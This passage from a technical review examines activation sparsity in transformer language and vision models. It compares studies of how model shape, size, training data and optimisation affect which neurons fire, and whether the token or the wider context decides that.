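Luo and colleagues trained 0.1-billion-parameter ReLU models with nine different width-depth ratios, where the width-depth ratio is the length of a token's vector divided by the number of layers. The limit activation ratio rose linearly until the width-depth ratio reached about 114, then stayed at around 8%.

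Deeper and narrower models were sparser, up to a point. Very deep and narrow models predicted text worse, which Luo and colleagues attribute to unstable training. Models with width-to-depth ratios between 74 and 282 predicted text best. Luo and colleagues tested the effect of shape at only one model size.

Li and colleagues had already varied the depth of T5 while keeping everything else fixed. Many middle layers of a 32-layer version had less than 1% nonzero activations, but no layer of any shallower version did.

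They also varied the number of neurons per layer on its own. Wider layers were sparser by the usual definition, because a smaller share of their neurons was active, but more neurons fired for each token. For example, if 3% of 3,072 neurons fire, about 92 are active. If the layer grows to 12,288 neurons and 1.5% fire, about 184 are active.

### Larger models

Li and colleagues found that larger standard T5 models tended to be sparser than smaller ones.

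Luo and colleagues found almost no such trend when they kept the width-depth ratio between 48 and 56. From 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters, the limit activation ratio rose by 1.7 percentage points in the ReLU models and fell by 2.7 in the SiLU models. They call the dependence on size weak, which is fair in percentage points, but the ReLU models' rise from 6.1% to 7.8% is a relative increase of more than a quarter. The ratio for the 2.4-billion-parameter model was 6.5%, so it doesn't rise or fall steadily with size.

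Sparsity also hardly varies with size in the OPT models, which use ReLU. Mirzadeh and colleagues found that 96% of activations were zero in the models with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and 97% in the 6.7-billion-parameter model.

Szatkowski and colleagues measured critical sparsity, the highest sparsity at which a model keeps at least 99% of its performance, in newer and larger models that all use SiLU or GELU.

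| Family | Critical sparsity by model size |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 1B: 50%, 4B: 59%, 12B: 69%, 27B: 74% |
| Llama 3 | 1B: 44%, 3B: 50%, 8B: 52% |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B: 47%, 1.5B: 50%, 3B: 71%, 7B: 61%, 14B: 72%, 32B: 66% |

Tolerance for sparsity rose steadily with model size in Gemma 3 and Llama 3, and unevenly in Qwen2.5. It also varied between tests and was usually higher on tests the model did well on, though there were many exceptions. But in two mixture-of-experts models, the experts' average tolerance was about the same on every test. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest that the differences between tests average out over many experts.

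Instruction tuning after pretraining can affect sparsity as much as model size does. It raised the critical sparsity of Gemma 3 27B from 74% to 84%, a difference nearly as large as that between the 4B and 12B models. It made no difference to Gemma 3 1B, and it lowered the critical sparsity of Qwen2.5-3B by 11 percentage points.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) report a similar trend with model size in *Scaling Large Language Models with Fully Sparse Activations*. They trained models in which the input to every matrix multiplication was sparse, in both the attention and feedforward layers. These models predicted text less well than dense ones, but the gap narrowed as the models grew and hardly depended on the amount of training data. Larger dense models also had sparser activations to begin with, and their performance fell less when sparsity was added after training.

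A narrowing gap is weaker evidence than it seems. In an earlier study with models of 300 million to 7 billion parameters, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Q-Sparse*, kept only the largest activations and fitted a formula to the prediction loss of a model with N parameters and sparsity S:

L(N, S) = E + A(S)/Nᵅ, where A(S) = B + C exp(β/(1 − S))

E is the part of the loss that no model can remove, however large. With α = 0.10, a tenfold increase in size shrinks the gap between a sparse and a dense model by about 21%. But it also shrinks the dense model's own removable loss, L(N, 0) − E, by 21%. Dividing one by the other gives

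(L(N, S) − L(N, 0)) / (L(N, 0) − E) = A(S)/A(0) − 1

which does not contain N at all. With the fitted constants, 50% sparsity adds 5% to the removable loss, 80% adds 22% and 90% adds 57%, whatever the size of the model. According to this formula, larger models lose less from sparsity only because they have less to lose.

Larger models also tolerate moderate sparsity. Liu et al., in *Training-Free Activation Sparsity in Large Language Models*, removed 40–50% of activations throughout Llama and Mistral models of 7 to 70 billion parameters with little loss of performance and no retraining.

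### Explaining the disagreement

The T5 models did not keep the same proportions as they grew, which probably explains most of the difference between the T5 results and those of Luo and colleagues.

| T5 model | Vector length | Encoder layers | Vector length per layer | Neurons per layer | Neurons per vector entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 512 | 6 | 85 | 2,048 | 4 |
| Base | 768 | 12 | 64 | 3,072 | 4 |
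| Large | 1,024 | 24 | 43 | 4,096 | 4 |
| 3B | 1,024 | 24 | 43 | 16,384 | 16 |
| 11B | 1,024 | 24 | 43 | 65,536 | 64 |

The models become deeper relative to their width from Small to Large. Their feedforward layers become 16 times as wide from Large to 11B, while their input and output vectors stay the same length. Li and colleagues found that each change increased sparsity on its own. Luo and colleagues kept the width-depth ratio nearly constant and gave every model 2.5 neurons per vector entry, so neither factor could have affected sparsity much in their experiments.

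Unequal training is a less likely explanation. Li and colleagues usually trained models of every size for 100,000 steps, or about 13 billion tokens on the encoder side. According to Luo and colleagues' curves, larger ReLU models need more data to reach their sparsity limit, so at this stage they should still be denser than they will become. That would weaken the trend Li and colleagues found, in which larger models are sparser.

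Model shape explains the results of Szatkowski and colleagues less well. They suggest that uneven growth may cause the irregularities in Qwen2.5, and the step from the 3B to the 7B model fits this explanation: the width-depth ratio jumps from 57 to 128, and critical sparsity falls by ten points. But from the 14B to the 32B model, the number of layers rises from 48 to 64 and the number of neurons per layer doubles, while the vectors stay the same length. Both changes made T5 sparser, yet critical sparsity drops from 72% to 66%. Gemma 3 is also an exception, because its width-depth ratio rises from 44 to 87 as the models grow, but they tolerate more sparsity.

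Differences in the measures probably matter more here. Critical sparsity, unlike a count of zeros or CETT-PPL-1%, depends on whether the model still answers test questions correctly. When a model scores the right answer far above the alternatives, it takes larger errors inside its layers to change the answer. If larger models have wider margins between these scores, their critical sparsity will be higher even if their neurons contribute as evenly as those in smaller models.

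When Szatkowski and colleagues made both the inputs of the feedforward layers and the neurons' values sparse, larger models kept their accuracy at lower values of p, which means they could do without a larger share of the total activation. At least some of the rise in critical sparsity with model size therefore comes from greater tolerance for error.

It may not be all of it. Szatkowski and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the activations, which estimates how many independent directions they vary in and does not depend on test answers. Let σₖ be the singular values of a matrix with one row of activations per token, which measure how much the activations extend in each direction, and let pₖ be σₖ divided by their sum. Then

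effective rank = exp(−Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ)

The effective rank is 4 if four directions matter equally and the others not at all, and close to 1 if one direction dominates. The ratio of effective rank to the number of neurons fell as Gemma and Llama models grew, which suggests that larger models have more redundancy. However, effective rank can't exceed the number of tokens in the matrix, so if that number stayed fixed while the layers grew wider, part of the fall would be due to this limit.

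The two studies also covered different size ranges. Luo and colleagues' largest SiLU model had 1.2 billion parameters, while Szatkowski and colleagues tested models of up to 32 billion. Larger SiLU models were somewhat sparser in both studies, but the size of the effect differed. In Luo and colleagues' models, sparsity nearly stopped increasing after 0.4 billion parameters, where the limit activation ratio was 38.5%, only 0.3 points above that of the largest model. In Szatkowski and colleagues' tests of Llama 3, critical sparsity rose by more than 7 points from 1 to 8 billion parameters. Applying CETT-PPL-1% to a family of proportionally scaled models of up to 30 billion parameters would show whether the measure or the size range explains the difference.

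### Sparsity and specialization in larger models

If a larger model is sparser, its average neuron fires on a smaller share of tokens. This could mean that each neuron has a narrower function, but a narrower function need not correspond more closely to a skill. In network B from the eight-neuron example, neurons 1 and 2 fire on digits. If we replace them with ten pairs, one for each digit, two neurons still fire on every token, but the layer now has 26 neurons, so sparsity rises from 75% to 92%. The digit neurons have become more specialized, but arithmetic is no easier to remove without damaging poetry.

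Luo and colleagues make the opposite inference. They found that sparsity hardly depends on model size and assume that specialization does not either. As support, they report that neurons in models of different sizes had similar distributions of firing frequency on four kinds of training text, except in the first and last layers. For most of the 71,549 different tokens they compared, the share of activated neurons was also about the same in every model.

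From this they build an explanation of why larger models take longer to reach their limit. Suppose that the d neurons of a layer sort themselves into G groups with different functions, that group i needs tᵢ neurons, and that tᵢ/d is the same in models of every size. A neuron may belong to several groups or to none. The number of possible arrangements is then

T(d) = ∏ᵢ C(d, tᵢ)

where C(d, tᵢ) is the number of ways to choose tᵢ neurons from d. It grows extremely fast. For a single group that needs half of the neurons, there are 6 arrangements with 4 neurons, 70 with 8 and 12,870 with 16. Luo and colleagues conclude that larger models need more training to settle into one of them. However, training does not try arrangements one after another, so having more of them need not make it slower.

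The larger problem is that both observations are about how many neurons fire and how often, not what they fire on. In networks A and B, each token activates two of the eight neurons, so the activation ratio is the same for every token in both. With a suitable mixture of text, the neurons' firing frequencies could match too, even though one network is organized by skill and the other by kind of token. Two models of different sizes could differ in the same way without these statistics showing it.

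Luo and colleagues also observed that the activation ratio keeps changing after the prediction loss has nearly levelled off, and they suggest using the ratio to monitor how specialization develops. But in SiLU models the ratio rises throughout training. If a falling ratio meant growing specialization, these models would become less specialized as they trained, even though their test scores are comparable to those of the ReLU models.

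Studies that measure selectivity directly suggest that specialization changes with model size. In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026), Dravid, Bahri and colleagues looked for neurons that recur in separately trained language models of about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They ran the same roughly 10 million tokens through two models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one with those of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as shared if each was the other's best match. Untrained networks had few such pairs.

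The number of shared neurons grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 50 times as many neurons would have about 10 times as many shared ones, so their proportion would fall to about a fifth of its original value. In larger models, the shared neurons were more selective and more often specific to domains such as code and mathematics. The other neurons, which made up a growing majority, remained less selective.

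This split may explain why another study found the reverse. *Learning Towards Emergence* (2025) scored 1,000 randomly chosen neurons in models of each size on how selectively they responded to one feature of the text, such as its language or, for code, its programming language. The scores fell as the models grew. A random sample from a large model would consist mostly of neurons that are not shared, so its average score could fall while a minority of neurons became more selective.

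*Learning from Emergence* (2023) switched off a neuron specific to French in Pythia models with 70 million, 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters. The loss on text in various languages rose less in the larger models. But one neuron is a much smaller part of a large model, and other neurons may do the same work, so this result does not show that the larger models handle French in a less specialized way.

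Dravid and colleagues' results are the best evidence here that size and specialization are connected, but they concern selectivity, meaning which inputs a neuron responds to. A neuron that fires mainly on code might only be responding to brackets and indentation.

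## Why sparsity appears during training

Li and colleagues trained vision transformers on data without structure, and the networks still became sparse. This is evidence that sparsity does not come from structure in the training data, such as the division of text into subjects and tasks.

### Training on meaningless data

Researchers have considered three possible causes of sparsity. Labels might sort the data into groups that a few neurons can represent. Natural images might have a simple structure that can be described compactly. Or the network might have so much spare capacity that it can fit its training data with few neurons. This capacity does not depend on meaningful data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports that networks can learn random labels perfectly if they see the same examples many times.

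Li and colleagues trained 12-layer ViT models on altered versions of ImageNet-21k, a collection of 14 million labelled images. In the first experiment, they replaced 50%, 70% or 100% of the labels with random ones. In the second, they replaced every image with random pixels. In the third, they generated new random images with random labels throughout training, so that the model never saw the same pair twice and could not memorize anything. All three experiments used the same number of training steps.

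| Training data | Active neurons | Change in pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Real images, all labels random | under 10% in every layer | first five layers sparser, last seven denser |
| Random pixels | under 10% in every layer | first four layers sparser, last few denser |
| Endless random images and labels | nearly 10% to 20% in layers five to eight | first four layers sparser, middle layers much denser |

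About half of the neurons are active before training, so all three networks became much sparser during training. Sparsity doesn't require meaningful labels, natural images or the ability to fit the data, although each affects how sparse the network becomes. Raising the share of random labels to 70% made the network sparser, so sparsity can increase as the data become less meaningful.

What the networks could learn differed between these experiments. With random labels, the images still contain edges, textures and objects that the network can learn. With random pixels, the network can memorize individual images because they repeat during training. With endless random data, there is nothing to learn, and the best prediction is the same for every image.

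Li and colleagues also trained simpler networks, with a single layer of ReLU neurons, on data the size of MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. On endless random data, almost no neurons fired by the end of training, and accuracy stayed at 10%, chance level for ten categories. A network whose output did not depend on its input would behave this way. On a fixed set of random examples, few neurons fired in networks too narrow to fit the data. The share of neurons that fired rose around the width at which networks began to fit the data, then fell again in networks wide enough to memorize all of it. Low activity can therefore accompany either a failure to learn or full memorization.

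All of these experiments used images. Language models would probably show the same result, but testing this would require training one on text without structure.

### The first gradient step

Li and colleagues suspect that the training process itself causes sparsity. Each training step computes the gradient of the loss, which measures how much the loss would rise if each quantity in the network increased slightly, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss. They proved that at the very start of training, these adjustments tend to reduce every positive activation, whatever the data.

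Their theorem applies to a network whose last step is a layer of ReLU neurons with inputs pᵢ and output Σᵢ σ(pᵢ)vᵢ. It assumes that the output vectors vᵢ are random, average to zero and are uncorrelated with one another, and that the target y does not depend on them. Common ways of setting the initial weights satisfy these conditions. For squared error, the loss is

ℓ = ½‖Σᵢ σ(pᵢ)vᵢ − y‖²

Expanding the square gives products of different neurons' vectors, and products of each vector with y. All of these average to zero over the random vectors, which leaves

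E[ℓ] = ½ Σᵢ σ(pᵢ)² E‖vᵢ‖² + ½‖y‖²

If neuron i is active, σ(pᵢ) = pᵢ, and the slope of the expected loss with respect to pᵢ is pᵢ E‖vᵢ‖². This slope is positive, so lowering pᵢ lowers the expected loss. This happens because the neuron's output has no relation to the target yet and only adds error.

The argument for cross-entropy, the loss that language models use, is similar. The slope is

∂ℓ/∂pᵢ = Σₘ (qₘ − yₘ) vᵢₘ

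where qₘ is the probability that the network assigns to option m, and yₘ is 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The products yₘvᵢₘ average to zero as before. But an active neuron with a large vᵢₘ raises the score of option m and therefore qₘ, so qₘ and vᵢₘ tend to be high together. The average of qₘvᵢₘ is positive, and so is the expected slope.

Li and colleagues found that in the language model BERT, the average input to the activation function started at zero and soon became negative. In T5, the share of active neurons fell steeply early in training, then stayed fairly stable.

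But the proof covers only the first training step. After one update, the output vectors depend on the targets, and a neuron that has begun to help with prediction may receive a gradient that strengthens it. The proof also applies only to the last feedforward layer, while sparsity appears in all of them. The slope shrinks to zero along with the activation, so by itself it explains weak activations better than exact zeros. Exact zeros may arise because a neuron uses the same weights for every token, so a change that weakens it on one token can make its input negative on another.

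The theorem does not distinguish among active neurons, so it does not explain why one neuron would stay active on arithmetic and another on French.

### Noise from large training steps

Another explanation, which covers more of training, is the noise in stochastic gradient descent (SGD). SGD estimates the gradient from a small random batch of examples, so every step is partly random. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) argues that large steps keep this noise strong for long enough to make a network sparse.

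With large steps, the weights jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other instead of settling at the bottom, and the loss levels off. Since the noise in SGD grows with the loss, the noise stays strong too.

The noise affects some weights more than others. In a network with one hidden layer, h(x) = Σⱼ aⱼσ(wⱼ · x), if neuron j fires on an example, aⱼ and wⱼ both affect the prediction, so noise from that example reaches both. If the neuron does not fire, neither weight affects the prediction, so no noise reaches them. A neuron that fires on many examples therefore receives more noise than one that fires on few.

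Noise can shrink a quantity when the noise is proportional to that quantity. Suppose a number grows or shrinks by 50% at each step with equal probability. One increase and one decrease multiply it by 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. The number's average over all runs stays the same, but in almost every run it approaches zero. Andriushchenko and colleagues conjecture that SGD noise similarly reduces how strongly the network's predictions depend on its weights, and that in ReLU networks this favours neurons that fire on as few training examples as possible. Not everything shrinks to zero, because the network must still fit the data.

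They draw on a proof for a much simpler model, the diagonal linear network, which gives each input a weight equal to the product of two parameters. Their own test used 80 training examples with 200 inputs each, only 20 of which mattered. With large steps, SGD moved towards a solution that used few inputs. Full gradient descent, which has no sampling noise, generally did not find the sparsest solution even with large steps.

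For real networks the theory remains a conjecture, but experiments are consistent with it. Andriushchenko and colleagues trained DenseNets, which are deep image-recognition networks, and measured the share of distinct active neurons near the output, counting each group of highly correlated neurons as one. This share was typically 50–60% with small learning rates and 10–20% with large ones. Because correlated neurons were counted together, these figures are not activation ratios, and part of the difference could come from neurons becoming more alike. But Li and colleagues counted each neuron separately and still found that higher learning rates produced fewer nonzero activations in their simple networks.

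Sparsity is harder to explain in transformers because developers usually train them with Adam or similar methods, which adjust the step size for each weight. Li and colleagues could not train T5 or ViT effectively with plain SGD, so they compared SGD and Adam on ResNets, a type of image network. Adam made some layers sparser than SGD did and left others about the same. So sparsity does not depend on plain SGD, but the comparison does not show that the same kind of noise causes it under Adam.

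### Flat minima

*A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2023) connects sparsity to the shape of the loss around the final weights. At a flat minimum, small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. Many researchers believe SGD favours flat minima because its noise tends to push the weights out of narrow ones.

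Changing the weights of an early layer changes the inputs of every later layer. To keep the loss low, the later layers must tolerate small changes in their inputs, and silent ReLU neurons help with this. A neuron with kᵢ · x = −2 outputs zero, and still does if the changed input raises this value to −1.9. An active neuron would pass the change on, so a change has fewer paths to spread through when fewer neurons are active.

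This robustness applies only to small disturbances. Two very different inputs can still activate different neurons, as Peng and colleagues point out, so a robust network can distinguish between them.

Smaller weights, like sparsity, can make a network less sensitive. Peng and colleagues argue that ordinary training limits the alternatives to sparsity, partly because weights tend to grow. Their result for transformers assumes training with deliberate disturbances such as dropout, which randomly switches off units.

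A follow-up, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, replaces some of these assumptions with an exact equation. The gradient of the loss with respect to a neuron's input weights kᵢ is (∂ℓ/∂aᵢ)x if the neuron fires, where aᵢ is its activation, and zero if it does not. Only active neurons therefore contribute to the squared length of the gradient over all input weights in the layer. If G is the average of this squared length over the training data, then

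average number of active neurons = G / S

where S is the average of ‖x‖²(∂ℓ/∂aᵢ)² over all cases in which a neuron fires. With cross-entropy loss, G is also a measure of flatness, and a smaller G means a flatter loss. (A transformer processes many tokens with the same weights, and their gradients can cancel. Peng and colleagues avoid this by calculating as if each token had its own copy.)

Suppose G is 30 and S is 0.1, so that 300 neurons are active on average. If training raises G to 60 and S to 0.6, the average falls to 100. Peng and colleagues found this pattern in a ViT, where both quantities rose during training but S rose faster.

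The equation follows from how gradients work and holds for any ReLU layer, trained or untrained, so it cannot by itself explain why training makes a layer sparse. The measurements also do not fit neatly with the idea that a tendency toward flatness causes sparsity, because G rose as the network became sparser, meaning the loss became less flat by this measure. Peng and colleagues say they cannot explain theoretically why the quantities change as they do, but they conjecture that sparsity is the main remaining way for training to improve flatness.

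Peng and colleagues' experiment with unusual activation functions is more informative because it separates zero output from constant output, which coincide in ReLU. They trained ViTs on small images using functions with a constant region at a nonzero value. In most feedforward layers, at least 70% of the neurons' inputs ended up in the constant region, so at least 70% of the activations were nonzero. This tendency remained when the region was moved left, right, up or down.

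Training apparently favours neurons that don't respond to small changes in their input, and with ReLU these are the silent ones. This is evidence against a general tendency for training to push activations towards zero, although the networks included an extra component meant to strengthen the effect. It also means that sparsity can involve constant nonzero outputs as well as zeros. A neuron in the constant region of its activation function adds the same vector to every token that puts it there, so it distinguishes those tokens no better than a silent neuron would.

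*Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a theoretical account of early alignment, in which extremely small initial weights quickly turn towards a few shared directions at the start of training. This reduces the number of distinct neurons but not necessarily the number that fire, since identical neurons fire on the same inputs.

### From cause to function

One could argue from these results that sparsity is no evidence that neurons have separate functions, because it arises even when the data contain no skills to learn.

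The argument is right that if networks become sparse when trained on either natural images or random pixels, sparsity alone reveals little about what a network has learned.

The choice of neurons need not be arbitrary, because how many neurons fire and which ones fire can have different causes. The top-k version of T5 is a clear example. Its sparsity was set by a rule rather than by the data, yet it lost almost no accuracy, which would be very hard to explain if the active neurons had been selected at random for each token.

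The theories of noise and flatness are also compatible with functional specialization. In the diagonal network, noise removes most of the inputs, but the data determine which ones remain. If the conjecture about ReLU networks is correct, noise makes a neuron fire less often, while fitting the data keeps it active on the examples where it helps. Neither theory addresses whether those examples share a word, a topic or a skill.

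Networks can learn useful functions even when trained on random labels. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) showed that the main directions of the weights in image networks trained this way align with the main directions of variation in the images. When then trained on new images, these networks often learned faster than networks starting from scratch, even after accounting for simple effects such as the size of the weights. However, later layers specialize in ways that can hide this benefit.

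The random-pixel experiment also removes the structure of images, but a network that memorizes random pictures could still have neurons that respond selectively to particular pictures. Li and colleagues reported how many neurons fired in these networks, but that count cannot show whether it was arbitrary which neurons fired for a given picture.

Researchers could test how training data affects selectivity by comparing equally sparse networks trained on different data. They might train three language models with the same top-k rule, setting k low enough that every model has k active neurons on nearly every token. One model would train on natural text, one on the same documents with each document's words shuffled, and one on words drawn at random from the whole collection. Shuffling keeps a document's vocabulary, and therefore much of its topic, but destroys its grammar and reasoning.

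The researchers would then run all three models on the same natural text and measure how well each neuron's activation distinguishes one task from another when the current token is the same, such as the digit 7 in a sum and in a poem. If the neurons of all three were equally selective, the selectivity would come from the architecture, the sparsity rule or the test text rather than from anything the models had learned about language. If the model trained on shuffled text matched the one trained on natural text, and both were more selective than the third, vocabulary and topic would be enough to explain the result. Only greater selectivity in the model trained on natural text would show that the choice of neurons depends on structure beyond vocabulary. Repeating the experiment with several values of k would show whether sparsity itself makes neurons more selective.

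## Whether the token or the wider context decides which neurons fire

A neuron can be silent on a particular token for four different reasons, and a measure of activation sparsity counts them all alike.

| Reason for the silence | What would make the neuron fire |
|---|---|
| The neuron is dead | nothing |
| It rarely fires in any text | more text of any kind |
| It responds to a certain token or short phrase | that token or phrase |
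| It responds to the wider context | the same token in a different text |

The reasons can overlap, since a neuron that responds only to an uncommon word also fires rarely. But a neuron's firing could reflect a skill only if it depends on the wider context, because neurons that depend on the token alone behave like those in network B of the eight-neuron example.

### Dead neurons and token detectors

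*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) recorded which neurons fired in OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The models processed more than 20 million tokens of text, including encyclopedia articles, online discussions, code, mathematics problems, legal documents and medical abstracts. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never fired on this text.

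Dead neurons were common in the first half of the network and absent from the second. Larger models had more dead neurons, and the other neurons in those models fired less often. The 350-million-parameter model was an exception and had no dead neurons. It rescales each token's vector after every attention and feedforward layer, while the other models rescale it before, so this small design difference may be enough to prevent dead neurons.

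Some of these neurons may still fire on other text, since a neuron that fires on average once per 100 million tokens has about an 82% chance of not firing in a sample of 20 million.

Voita and colleagues looked for dead neurons, which never fire on any token in their data, and concluded that only the first half of the network is sparse. Mirzadeh and colleagues instead counted zero activations, and found that they made up more than 90% of the total in every layer of OPT. Both results can hold because most neurons in the later layers are silent on any one token, but all of them fire on some token. Dead neurons can therefore explain much of the sparsity in early layers but none of it in late ones.

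To find neurons that respond to particular tokens, Voita and colleagues applied three conditions:

1. Between one and five different tokens account for at least 95% of the neuron's firing.
2. The neuron fires at least 95% of the time when such a token appears. Tokens that fail this condition drop out.
3. The tokens that remain still account for at least 95% of the neuron's firing.

Condition 2 excludes the influence of context. A neuron that fired on "bank" only in sentences about rivers would fail it.

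The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 neurons that met all three conditions. Most of them responded to variants of a single word, such as "school", "School", "schools" and "schooling". The neurons in each layer mostly responded to different tokens than the neurons in earlier layers did, and all 5,351 together covered more than 10,000 tokens.

These token detectors make up only about 0.2% of the model's roughly 2.4 million feedforward neurons. Many more neurons in the early layers of the largest models met only condition 1. They fire on very few tokens, but not necessarily every time those tokens appear, so context may still influence them. Voita and colleagues found similar patterns for phrases of two and three tokens.

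The output vectors suggest what the detectors do. The "school" neuron raises the scores of next words such as "girl", "boy" and "district", and lowers the score of "school" itself. More than 80% of the detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. This helps the model replace information about the current word with a prediction of the next one, which is useful in almost any task that involves the word.

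### Contextual sparsity

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Deja Vu* that for any input, a small part of a model, which differs from input to input, can produce nearly the same output as the whole. They called this contextual sparsity. The part consists of feedforward neurons and attention heads, the units of an attention layer that each gather information from other tokens in their own way.

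Deja Vu tested whether a small set of neurons and attention heads, chosen for each input, can closely reproduce the full model's output. It ran each input twice through OPT models with 30, 66 and 175 billion parameters, first using the full model to record which neurons and heads produced large outputs, then using only those. The two passes gave similar predictions and test scores, even though the second skipped up to about 95% of the neurons and 80% of the heads for a given token. In the largest model, where each feedforward layer has 49,152 neurons, this means as few as about 2,500 per layer were enough.

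This test shows that a small set of neurons is enough, but finding that set required running the full model first. To save computation, Liu and colleagues trained a small network for each layer to predict which neurons would matter. These predictors were over 99% accurate in early layers and around 93% accurate in the last ones. Those figures are hard to judge, because if accuracy counts every neuron equally, a predictor that labeled every neuron silent would be right about 95% of the time. The model's performance is better evidence. When the 175-billion-parameter model used only the 15% of neurons that the predictors selected, it scored 76.2% on LAMBADA, compared with 75.8% for the full model, and its other scores also barely changed.

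The predictors' input was the token's vector inside the network, which already contains information from earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues also tried choosing neurons without context. They gave every layer the token's original embedding, its vector before any attention layer, and recorded which neurons responded strongly. A model restricted to those neurons lost accuracy even when it skipped only half its parameters.

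They conclude that sparsity depends on both the tokens and how they interact. This is plausible, but the test may understate how well token identity predicts which neurons fire. In normal use, later layers never receive the original embedding. Liu and colleagues found that a token's vector changes most in the first layer, so even the second layer's normal input is quite different from the embedding. A neuron in layer 50 might fire on every occurrence of "school" in normal use and still not respond to the raw embedding of "school".

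A fairer test would use a lookup table of how often each neuron fires on each token. Let f be the share of all tokens on which a neuron fires, and f_w the share of occurrences of token w on which it fires. The share of the neuron's variation that token identity explains is

Var(f_w) / (f(1 − f))

where the variance weights each token by how common it is. The result is 1 for a neuron that always fires on "school" and never on anything else, and 0 for a neuron that fires equally often on every token. Suppose that 6% of tokens are digits, and that a neuron fires on half of the occurrences of each digit and on nothing else. It then fires on 3% of all tokens, and token identity explains 48% of its variation. The rest depends on what surrounds the digit.

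In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI had GPT-4 write an explanation of each neuron, scored how well it predicted the neuron's activations, and compared the explanation with a table of the neuron's average activation on each token. According to Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, scores were generally low and fell with depth. This would be expected if deeper neurons depended more on context, but they could also be harder to describe for other reasons.

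*Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) gives direct evidence of how context can make a neuron fire. It describes attention heads that detect contexts in which a certain next token is likely, and then activate a neuron in a later layer that helps predict that token.

A neuron that helps predict one particular token can depend on context, but its function is far narrower than a skill. A neuron that fires on a digit only after the word "page" also depends on context, yet it is no more involved in arithmetic than a neuron that fires on every digit.

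Voita and colleagues found neurons whose firing depends mainly on a token's position rather than on the content of the text. In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons each fire within certain ranges of positions, and together they cover every position in a 2,048-token text. The same word can activate one of them near the beginning of a document and another near the end, whether the document is an encyclopedia article or a computer program. A test that only checked whether the active neurons change when the same token appears elsewhere would count these neurons as context-dependent, even though the surrounding words have little effect on them.

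### How long a firing pattern lasts

A phrase lasts a few tokens, while a topic or task often lasts a whole passage. If a task determined which neurons were available, many neurons should stay in use, and many others stay silent, until the task changed.

Mirzadeh and colleagues looked for this kind of reuse in the OPT model with 6.7 billion parameters, in which about 97% of activations are zero. They measured the share of neurons that had not yet fired at a given point in a text. After 150 tokens of WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, about half of the neurons were still unused.

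They compared their results with what would happen if every neuron in a layer fired at random at the layer's average rate. At 97% sparsity, the chance that a neuron stays silent for 150 tokens would be

0.97¹⁵⁰ ≈ 1%

Mirzadeh and colleagues describe the large gap between 1% and 50% as a clear pattern of reuse. But the calculation assumes that all neurons in a layer fire equally often and that their firing on one token is independent of their firing on the next. If the neurons' base rates (how often each fires in general) differ, many can remain unused even when context has no effect.

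If neuron i has base rate fᵢ and fires independently on each token, the expected share of unused neurons after t tokens is the average of (1 − fᵢ)ᵗ over all neurons. Neurons with low rates dominate this average, so unequal rates always make it larger than equal rates with the same mean would. As an illustration, suppose that half of the neurons fire on 0.1% of tokens and half on 5.9%. The mean is still 3%, but after 150 tokens the share of unused neurons is

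½ × 0.999¹⁵⁰ + ½ × 0.941¹⁵⁰ ≈ 43%

This is close to the observed half, although every neuron in the illustration ignores context completely.

One way to separate the two explanations is to compare 150 consecutive tokens from one text with 150 tokens that each come from a different text. The table shows the expected share of unused neurons in four hypothetical layers where the average neuron fires on 3% of tokens.

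| Imagined layer | 150 tokens from one text | 150 tokens from 150 texts |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons fire on 3% of tokens | 1% | 1% |
| Half fire on 0.1% and half on 5.9% | 43% | 43% |
| Half are dead and half fire on 6% | 50% | 50% |
| Each text silences a random half, and the others fire on 6% | 50% | 1% |

The two samples give different results only in the last layer, because that is the only layer where the surrounding text affects which neurons fire. Mirzadeh and colleagues' baseline uses each layer's average sparsity rather than the firing rates of individual neurons, so their measurement can't distinguish the last layer from the two above it.

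Neurons in pretrained transformers fire at very unequal rates, as in the T5 layer that Li and colleagues examined. The dead neurons that Voita and colleagues found in OPT are the extreme case. *Darkness Visible* (2026) lists seven neurons in a language model that fired on between 79% and 91% of 512,000 tokens, including one that fires on words such as "and" and "but" in the middle of a clause. When Liu and colleagues processed several inputs together, the number of neurons that at least one input needed grew more slowly than the number of inputs, which suggested to them that a minority of neurons accounts for a large share of the activity.

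Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested whether reusing neurons harms the model's predictions. After the model had read 128 tokens, they alternated between letting it use any neuron for a stretch of tokens and limiting it to neurons it had already used. Perplexity rose only slightly, and much less than when they limited the model to randomly chosen neurons. But the neurons already used are likely to include those with high base rates, which a random selection doesn't favour. A fixed set of the neurons that fire most often in other texts would have been a better comparison.

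Base rates also complicate the idea that neurons have inertia. *MOYU* (2024) says that neurons active on the previous token are more likely to be active on later ones, and regards this as unrelated to meaning. In the illustration with rates of 0.1% and 5.9%, a neuron that fired on the previous token has a 5.8% chance of firing on the next, nearly twice the average of 3%, even though firing on one token has no influence on the next. The chance is higher because a neuron that fired is probably one of the more active ones.

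Ma, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *First Activations Matter*, argue that earlier tokens affect the firing pattern more than the meaning of the current token does. They fed a model 16 tokens from a news article, first one at a time and then as a sequence. Different tokens produced more similar patterns in the sequence than they did alone. Ma and colleagues attribute this to a few earlier tokens that receive most of the attention.

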